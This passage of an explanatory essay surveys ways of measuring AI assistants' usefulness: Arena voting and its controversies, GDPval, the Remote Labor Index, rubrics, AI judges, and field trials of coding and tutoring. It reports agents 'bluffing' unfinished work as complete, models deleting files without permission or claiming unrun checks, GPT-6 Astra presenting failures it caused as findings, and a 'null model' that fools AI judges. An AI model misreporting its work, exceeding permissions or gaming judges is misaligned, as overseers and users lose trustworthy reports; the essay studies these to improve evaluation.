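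Arena correctly pointed out that the training experiment measured its 112% relative gain on ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is not evidence of the same gain on the live site. But in October 2026 Arena described training an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million of its users' votes together with explicit quality criteria. The generator rose to second place on the live image leaderboard. So training on Arena's votes can help a system win more of them, at least for images, where pleasing the viewer is a large part of the job.

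The paper ended with five recommendations. By October 2026 Arena had adopted one of them clearly and another in part:

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers may withdraw unreleased models, and Arena sends the results only to them |
| Cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time | No stated cap beyond the system's capacity |
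| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list of models retired from battles |

Arena did add other safeguards. It marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. A company that wants a score before its model is public must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also reweights the votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the ratings, but this can't correct for scores that a company chose not to publish.

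Outsiders can now rerun Arena's ranking code on the part of the data that Arena releases. In 2025, however, Singh and colleagues found that the released data left out private battles, which an auditor would need to measure selection. They also cite research showing that people can easily work out which model wrote a reply and then vote for a favourite. Arena uses bot detection and limits votes from each internet address to make this harder.

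### Length, style and truth

Llama 4 raised the more basic problem that a model can win votes through its style. A long reply with headings and bullet points looks thorough, and a voter may not read to the end. Arena's researchers had already tested for this in August 2024 by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry calculation for the differences between two replies in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Longer replies won more votes, and length mattered more than any of the formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

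This correction estimates how two models would compare if their replies had the same length and layout. It helps counter padding, but it also removes some of the real advantage of an assistant that writes more because it answers all of the user's question. The adjusted and unadjusted rankings measure slightly different things, and neither is simply the true one.

Voters also can't always tell whether a reply is correct, particularly when they asked because they didn't know the answer. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checks. According to its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, Arena extracts individual claims that can be checked on the web, and several verifiers check each one. Arena has labelled more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. By default, factual accuracy counts for 25% of the combined rating and users' preferences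 for the rest.

Arena says this weight is enough to keep inaccurate models from the top. It also admits that its checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find most useful. The 25% is a judgement about how much accuracy matters, and users can reasonably disagree with it. Someone who wants help with a short story may care much less about accuracy than someone who asks about a medicine. But by introducing the ranking, Arena has accepted that a user's vote isn't always enough to show which reply was more useful.

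### From a research project to a company

When LMArena relaunched as a company in 2025, it promised to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space". It raised $100 million that May, and in September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' feedback. In January 2026 LMArena announced another $150 million in funding, at a valuation of $1.7 billion according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). In October it raised $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

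Revenue grew even faster. Annualised revenue, which projects the current rate of sales over a year, was $30 million when the January round was announced (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026) and had reached $100 million by June. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this income depends on how much customers use the service, so it may not recur.

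Arena's customers include the companies whose models it ranks. They pay for a closer look at votes that volunteers cast for free. Singh and colleagues completed their audit before Arena had anything to sell, so the audit can't show whether paying customers do better on the leaderboard. But voting doesn't have to depend on such a company. *Computer Agent Arena*, for example, describes an open-source platform where people compare agents that operate a computer.

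Arena has meanwhile begun to measure more than votes. Few people want to watch two agents each spend an hour on the same spreadsheet, so its Agent Arena gives each user one agent and records what happens. Arena picks the agent's main model at random and compares the outcomes of that model's sessions with the average across models. If users marked 70% of tasks as successful with one model and 62% on average, that model's "net improvement" would be 8 points. Because the choice is random, no model is systematically given easier tasks.

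The first version averaged five measures:

- whether the user finally marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake to the user's satisfaction
- how quickly it recovered from a failed computer command
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

Arena revised these measures in November 2026. The first three are still based on users' opinions, but the last two come from the record of what the agent did. In one week, users gave the agents 160,480 tasks, far more than most fixed tests contain. Of these, 17.5% were writing code and 9.1% were creating documents. Because the tasks were people's own, the results are better evidence of usefulness than votes on trick questions about how many times a letter appears in a word.

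Users can be satisfied with flawed work. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may approve the work, and the bluff then counts as a success. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the index checks whether agents take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished. Arena argues for checking this on real work because fixed benchmarks stop working once a model recognises that it is being tested. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, but Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks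 they never ran.

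## The case for grading finished professional work

Outside AI, people can tell whether work is useful by whether someone will pay for it. Some researchers apply the same standard to assistants by giving an AI agent a job that a professional has done for money and asking experienced people whether the result is good enough to accept. A grader who opens every file is more likely to notice unfinished work than the users in Arena's sessions, who sometimes approved it. A finished job also tests things that a short answer can't, such as whether the figures on a slide match the ones in the spreadsheet.

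### GDPval and the work of 44 occupations

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, chose tasks based on where the US economy pays the most wages. They started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and in each sector they picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. To identify these occupations, they used GPT-4o to label tasks as digital or not, taking the tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

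People with at least four years' experience in these occupations, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks, basing them on real work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished deliverable, such as a slide deck or a design drawing. An average task takes a professional seven hours, and a few take weeks. Every task went through at least three human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has released the requests and files for 220 of them, five for each occupation. Every occupation counts equally in the overall score, regardless of how many people do the job or what it pays.

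Another expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the model's deliverable against the professional's, without labels showing which is which. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders could sometimes have guessed, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader with a strong opinion about AI could have used such clues to favor or penalize the model's work.

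In the first results, from October 2025, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of the seven models. Its files looked particularly good, but GPT-5 was more accurate. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared when the researchers prompted it to check its files carefully and look at the pages as images. The full prompt, which included other instructions, raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points.

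These scores are for models that are now more than a year old. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, its table of results included two other tests of knowledge work, one of which was the Remote Labor Index.

### An engagement ring, from brief to verdict

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers instead of asking experts to write tasks. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and collected 550 past projects, paying $41 for each on average. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240. Clients had paid for most of them. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the largest cost $22,500.

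In one project, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring. The existing ring has an emerald-cut stone, which is rectangular, and the client wants a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends. The job is to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and photorealistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. The only input is a photograph of the old ring with a table of its specifications.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how newer agents attempted such projects in mid-2026. Each agent had up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work. A second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and listed faults for the first agent to correct, repeating this until it found no more faults or the budget ran out.

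A human evaluator then reads the brief, studies the freelancer's ring and inspects the agent's files next to it. The evaluator gives one of three verdicts, with a written reason:

1. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

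Three people grade each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3, so a project that falls just short of a 2 adds nothing to it. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone had a crude, rounded shape. The Center for AI Safety says a client would not accept the ring as finished work.

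The best automation rate has risen quickly. Anthropic announced the latest model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's rate as 41.3%.

| Agent or model | Results published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
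| Claude Opus 4.8 | mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages, which all match whole numbers of projects out of 240. The scores therefore seem to include the ten public projects, although Mazeika and colleagues say the scores cover only the 230 private ones. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, gives no margins of error. By the usual formula, the margin on a score of 99 out of 240 is about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5.

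Better models probably account for most, but not all, of the rise since 2025. The most an agent could spend on a project rose from $30 in the original tests to $50 by mid-2026, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Agents also had more time, better software and the critic. Scale's staff organised the human grading for the mid-2026 results. Anthropic's table doesn't list who graded the work in November, so for now the 41.3% is the developer's own figure.

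### Whose work to test

In October 2025 the best model on GDPval matched or beat professionals nearly half the time, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index did so on 2.5% of projects. Both tests used real professional work and counted ties as successes. Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of work each test includes. GDPval has many writing, research and office document tasks. The Remote Labor Index has a lot of animation, 3D modelling and architecture, and it leaves out content writing because AI could already do many such projects. Leaving it out was a sensible way to measure progress, but it means the 2.5% doesn't estimate how much freelance work AI could do.

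Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing tasks by share of GDP. They work for SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, and argue that a test of the most advanced models should cover the fields where those models will matter most. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. It may be a good guide for a hedge fund deciding whether to pay for an expensive model, but it would be of little use to an estate agent.

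None of these tests starts from what people ask assistants to do. Miller and Tang (2025) did in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, which sorted common uses into six groups: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information. Professional benchmarks cover some of these well. For example, a GDPval task may require an assistant to find information in a dozen files and put it into a spreadsheet. But someone who wants comments on a draft plans to finish it themselves, so the assistant may not produce anything that a client would buy. People also use assistants for private matters, which no test of paid work covers.

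Grading finished work is a better fit for tasks that people used to give to someone else. In a US survey by Epoch AI, a research institute, and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task they or their team had previously passed to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, named by 7.1% of respondents. Another 5.7% named reading documents for work, and 5.3% named keeping records. These people have in effect replaced a professional's deliverable with an assistant's, which is the choice that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index try to reproduce. But the survey's most common examples are office tasks, and a score on ring design or animation is weak evidence of how well an assistant does those.

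### What a rubric adds, and what it misses

An overall verdict doesn't show exactly what was wrong, and two graders may reach it for different reasons. Many researchers therefore use a rubric, a written list of points for grading an open-ended answer. A rubric for the ring might include whether the stone has a marquise cut, whether there are images in both metals and whether the 3D file opens. The score is the share of points the work meets, sometimes with more weight on the important ones. Rubrics give partial credit and make it easier for a second grader to check the first grader's work.

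Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics but gave them up after finding that a deliverable could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. For example, someone writing a rubric for the ring in advance might not think to include the shape of the prongs, but a jeweller would notice it at once.

A rubric score is also easy to misread. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards set for employees. The test covered 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted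 it.

One mistake shows why the missing 35% mattered so much. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader using a rubric could give points for running the experiment and writing up a result, but the conclusion was false, and a user who trusted it would have been worse off than with no report.

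Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none met the employee standard. The results come from a few tasks at Epoch, a small organisation with high standards. Epoch also removed an easy task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. It now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that AI can already do keeps the test difficult, but it also hides some of the ways AI has become useful.

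Rubrics and overall comparisons can even disagree about the same models. Anthropic's November table gives both kinds of score for AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 met nearly the same share of the rubric, 61.8% and 61.2%, but in head-to-head comparisons Opus was rated 1800 and Gemini 1611. If these ratings use the same scale as Arena's, graders would prefer Opus about three times out of four. Opus evidently did something that the graders valued and the rubric left out. It might have been sound judgement or just attractive formatting, and the two scores can't show which.

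### AI judges and their biases

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use an AI judge instead. Thousands of AI verdicts may cost less than one day of an expert's time. In the simplest design, the judge compares two replies to the same request and picks the better one. It can also check a reply against a rubric, item by item.

AI judges have well-known biases. They may favour a reply because it comes first or second, so careful researchers run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. They tend to rate longer replies higher, which researchers can correct for statistically, as Arena does with its users' votes. They may also rate text in their own style higher, which gives an advantage to models from the same developer. Using judges from several developers reduces this style bias, but doesn't remove it if all the judges give higher ratings to similar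 prose styles.

Deliberate cheating is a more serious problem. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant text to every request. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, the null model won 86.5% of comparisons even after a correction for length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other tests with AI judges. The text was written to confuse the judge, so a weak model would not get such scores by accident. Anyone who read the replies would spot the trick immediately, but the paper warns that a developer could use a language model to write less obvious versions.

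GDPval and the Remote Labor Index still rely mainly on human graders. OpenAI offers an automated grader for GDPval's public tasks, but it recommends human experts and doesn't provide automated results for every task. To decide how far to trust such a grader, researchers compare how often it agrees with experts to how often experts agree with one another.

The raw percentages can mislead, because graders sometimes agree by luck. Two people who each tossed a coin to choose between two reports would agree half the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

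κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for graders who toss coins and 1 for graders who always agree. On GDPval, experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.42 for the experts and 0.32 for the grader. The grader's agreement beyond chance is therefore about a quarter lower than the experts'. Even people who know a job well often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better, so any single verdict is weak evidence.

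The same correction applies to the Remote Labor Index, whose evaluators agreed on 94.4% of verdicts. Nearly all of the work in 2025 was unacceptable, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The 94.4% is therefore almost no evidence that the evaluators could recognise acceptable work. When the index's evaluators compared two AI deliverables, they agreed 56.9% of the time against 33% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.36.

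Better evidence comes from the team's own checks. Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had accepted. Two of them also regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case where an evaluator had wrongly rejected the AI's work. With only 50 checks, up to 5.8% of rejections could still have been wrong, more than twice the best score at the time, 2.5%. Agents were clearly failing most projects in 2025, but that best score was less certain than it looked.

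The Center for AI Safety later tried to replace these evaluators with an AI judge that opened the files in real applications. The team set the judge's threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, in line with the human verdicts, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. So it could help a developer see which of two versions is better, but it would greatly overestimate how much work either could do.

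One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. The job was to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with photorealistic images of it. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D model and look around it to discover this, and current agents are still weak at using the software needed to do so. As AI models get better at making work look finished, a judge calibrated on older, cruder work will accept more than it should.

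An AI judge may also do badly on plain text when the grading calls for professional taste. It may be able to check whether a report has the right headings but not whether its main idea is good. If experts picked the better research proposal in each of 100 pairs and a judge agreed with them on 58, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so the judge may have done no better than chance.

### Cost, absent clients and developers' own tests

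Cost is a strong objection if people must do the grading. For GDPval, OpenAI took three samples of each model's work on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each sample, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time. A university group could hardly afford this for every new model.

The Remote Labor Index takes much less time to grade. Evaluating each of its 240 projects three times, at an average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation, takes about 137 hours. Running an agent on all the projects can cost up to $12,000 at the usual limit of $50 per project, or $36,000 at Fable 5's limit. But 11 minutes is a short time to judge work that took a professional a day or more. It was enough in 2025 because most deliverables had glaring faults, such as an eight-second video where the client wanted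 eight minutes, and evaluators could stop at the first fault serious enough to fail the work. Mazeika and colleagues expected grading to take longer as the work improved. If evaluators still spend only a few minutes on each project, they will miss more hidden mistakes, and the score will rise faster than the quality of the work.

Another objection is that real clients change their minds and leave things out, and that professionals ask them questions. GDPval's requests contain all the necessary context, and the agent gets one attempt. Agents on the original Remote Labor Index were explicitly told not to ask questions, and the benchmark excluded tutoring, project management and other work that depends on contact with people, so that every agent would face the same job. A high score therefore shows that an agent can carry out a clear brief, but not that it can help a client who doesn't yet have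 one. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request gave less context.

The comparison with a professional working alone also leaves out the most common arrangement, in which a person uses the assistant and corrects its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time saved if an expert tries a model first, checks the result and does the job over if the result isn't good enough. Suppose a job takes seven hours, checking takes one, and the model's work is acceptable 40% of the time. The expert then spends 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.2 hours on average, a saving of about a quarter. With a success rate below one in seven, trying the model would waste time. This calculation assumes that the expert always recognises bad work, which can only be tested in a field trial that compares people working with and without an assistant.

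Critics can point out that OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations, paid its experts and used it to rank its own products. A competitor's model came top in the first results, which partly answers this criticism, but outsiders can't check how OpenAI uses the 1,100 tasks it hasn't released. Researchers without a model to sell can do similar work. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI output on over 3,000 job tasks from people who do those jobs. They found that AI performed well and was improving quickly across a wide range of tasks, although they covered only text-based work.

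PeerBench proposes supervised tests run entirely by the research community instead of by developers. But a test can still be hard to check when its graders are independent. In October 2026, Epoch AI rated one of eight benchmarks as verified and three as flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four. It labels the *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info".

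## The case for measuring what people gain

Some researchers think that a test of usefulness must include the people who use the assistant. They define usefulness as a change in what a person achieves, and regard a correct answer, a response that wins a vote or an acceptable slide deck as only the assistant's output. For example, a pupil can get a flawless explanation of fractions and still fail a test on them.

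### Usefulness as a difference

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, turn this view into a definition:

utility = capability after using the AI system − capability before

The definition applies to a particular user, goal and setting, and utility can be negative. Capability is a list of measurements, such as the quality of a person's decisions or how much they remember, which Mondal and Bhardwaj prefer to report separately.

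The measured gain depends on what "before" means. Suppose a student solves 60% of algebra problems alone and 85% with an assistant open. The immediate help is worth 25 points. After a month of using the assistant, the student solves 64% alone, a gain of 4 points. But similar classmates who never used it have gone from 60% to 68%, because they also had a month of lessons. The student is now 4 points behind them. Subtracting an earlier score from a later one counts progress that would have happened without the assistant, so the definition works only with a comparison group, which Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend using.

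They support their argument with 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law, and find three kinds of failure. The first is relying on a convenient proxy. A healthcare algorithm used patients' predicted costs to represent their needs, and at the same risk score Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The second is ending measurement too early. Mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms within two or three weeks, but the evidence of benefit at longer follow-up is weak. The third is relying on averages, which can hide differences between groups, as when a personalised learning system raises the mean score but helps weaker students much less.

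Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they found or selected the cases, and they give the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places. All of the cases are failures or suspected failures. Several involve older software, such as an essay scorer and a tenant-screening score, although the paper's argument is about generative AI. A few aren't measured failures. In one, they infer from research on memory that AI summaries "plausibly degrade" long-term learning. The cases show that a system can score well and still fail its users, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers would have to choose a set of high-scoring systems without knowing how they turned out, then count both the successes and the failures.

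### A field trial, step by step

Comparing people who use an assistant with people who don't is misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) makes this point about university teaching, where an instructor's choices about AI depend on the instructor, the institution and the course. A field trial addresses this problem by randomly assigning who gets the assistant.

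The best-known trial with software developers comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use any AI tools for a task or had to work without generative AI. Most developers who used AI chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

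The outcome was the time the developers reported spending on a task, including any changes after a colleague's review. Becker and colleagues chose this because AI can increase the number of lines or updates a developer produces without getting more work done. They then compared the two conditions:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Becker and colleagues found that tasks took developers 19% longer on average when AI was allowed, as they would if the average were 119 minutes with AI allowed and 100 without. They used the developers' forecasts to adjust for the difficulty of the tasks. Every developer worked under both conditions, so neither condition could look better just because it had faster developers.

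Allowing for chance, the 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the data are compatible with almost no effect but not with the time savings that developers and outside experts expected. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of 39% and 38%. These experienced users were wrong even about whether the tool saved them time, which is a serious problem for any measure that relies on users' opinions.

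The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers knew them extremely well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. In an earlier experiment, which Becker and colleagues cite, developers built a very simple web server 56% faster with AI's help. That task was self-contained and resembled a lot of the code that models learn from.

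### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's results were unreliable. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither group's result rules out no effect.

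The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have to do half their work without it, although METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR (2026) that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. For example, suppose AI halves the time for 50 tasks and makes no difference to another 50 of the same length. The true saving is 25%, but if developers hold back 25 of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will find a saving of about 17%.

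METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but it can't tell by how much. Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to report how long each task took.

Researchers can get around the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody has to give up AI in this design, and because everyone does the same task, participants can't hold back tasks they'd rather not do without AI. But the design measures only the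 gain from one model to the next, in this pilot on a single task, and can't show how either model compares with no AI.

Even a reliable gain for one developer may not carry over to the employer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised software output. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. Firms chose when to adopt the tools, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial. Still, the choice of outcome matters, because a trial that timed developers only until they finished writing would have missed the extra work for reviewers.

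### Three trials of AI tutors

Some of the largest trials have been in education, and their results differ widely. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports that an AI tutor raised maths scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, which would take a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found much smaller gains in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) found that access to a tutor lowered grades at a large US public university.

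| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 12 schools | Students behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Assigned by chance | 48 classrooms | Year groups within each school | 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Tutor | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Khanmigo | Study assistant based on GPT-4o |
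| Use | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | Optional help during practice on Khan Academy | Optional help alongside a course |
| Comparison | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the tutor |
| Outcome | Test by an outside firm | School district's standard test | Final course grade |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 among sections of the same course |

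Part of the difference may be chance. The interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49, which includes the Tennessee result. It is wide because the 1,763 students were randomly assigned by classroom, in 48 classrooms. Students in a classroom share a teacher and influence one another, so they provide much less information than the same number of unrelated students. If each student had been assigned separately, the margin would be about 0.09 either way instead of 0.23. The university result is harder to reconcile with the other two.

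The most likely explanation is how students used the tutors. In Sierra Leone the teacher set the goals, pairs of students worked with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Classrooms averaged about 15 hours of use. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%.

In Tennessee, the typical student messaged Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. So the trial mostly measured practice on Khan Academy. Oreopoulos and Low note that other research predicts similar gains from the same practice without the tutor. Their trial had no group that used Khan Academy alone, so it can't separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of the practice.

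At the university, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations, which suggests that students used the tutor instead of part of the course. An earlier experiment supports this explanation. According to Oreopoulos and Low, school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it, and a version restricted to tutoring avoided this harm. Because that experiment compared two versions of one tool, it is better evidence that design matters than a comparison of three trials that differ in almost every way.

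The outcomes also deserve different amounts of trust. Google was testing its own product in Sierra Leone, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm to score the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. At the university, instructors gave the grades knowing whether their own classes had the tutor, and course grades often include credit for the kind of participation that fell. The estimated loss across all courses was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

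The result from that university may not hold at others. Another trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. In that trial, instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, and most of the scores came from supervised exams on paper. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes contrasting results from one researcher's two studies. One AI tutor seemed to help struggling middle-school students, and another harmed college students' grades.

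The averages also hide large differences between students. In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation higher a student scored at the start. A student who started one standard deviation below average would gain about 0.06, while one who started one standard deviation above would gain about 0.45. At the university, the estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college as for other students.

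A single trial can produce more than one headline number. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, stresses a gain of 0.14 in Tennessee, about twice the main result. The higher figure is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation, while the lower one covers everyone whose year group got the programme, including students who left it partway through. A school district deciding whether to buy the programme should use the lower figure, because some of its students will leave too.

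### Models change faster than trials finish

The main objection to field trials is that the model is out of date by the time the results appear. Google replaced the model in Sierra Leone six weeks into the trial. The university's tutor ran on GPT-4o, and METR's first trial used versions of Claude that are now several generations old. A company choosing between current models can't wait two school years for results.

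The objection applies most to estimates of the size of an effect. Findings about people may last longer. For example, a better model won't help a student who never asks it anything, and developers may keep misjudging how much time they save. But buyers still need current figures, and researchers have proposed several ways to get them.

One approach is a standing panel, in which people keep joining the same experiment and new models enter as companies release them. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Over two months in summer 2026, the researchers' company, Handshake AI, gave students a practice test for the GRE, a US exam for admission to graduate school. It randomly assigned each student to an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, an hour with a human tutor, or an hour of unrelated videos. The students then took a second test with new questions. Among the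 2,383 students analyzed, those with AI tutors gained 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Allowing for chance, the average gain with AI tutors was within about 2 percentage points of the gain with human tutors.

The result is a leaderboard of what people learned, but it can't rank similar tutors reliably. Each AI tutor had about 150 sessions, and students' gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The margin of error on the difference between two tutors is therefore nearly 4 points, more than half the average benefit of being tutored at all. Tutors added later also taught different students from the early ones, so a permanent panel would need to keep some older models running for comparison. Because students took the second test right after the lesson, the scores don't show what they remembered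 a month later.

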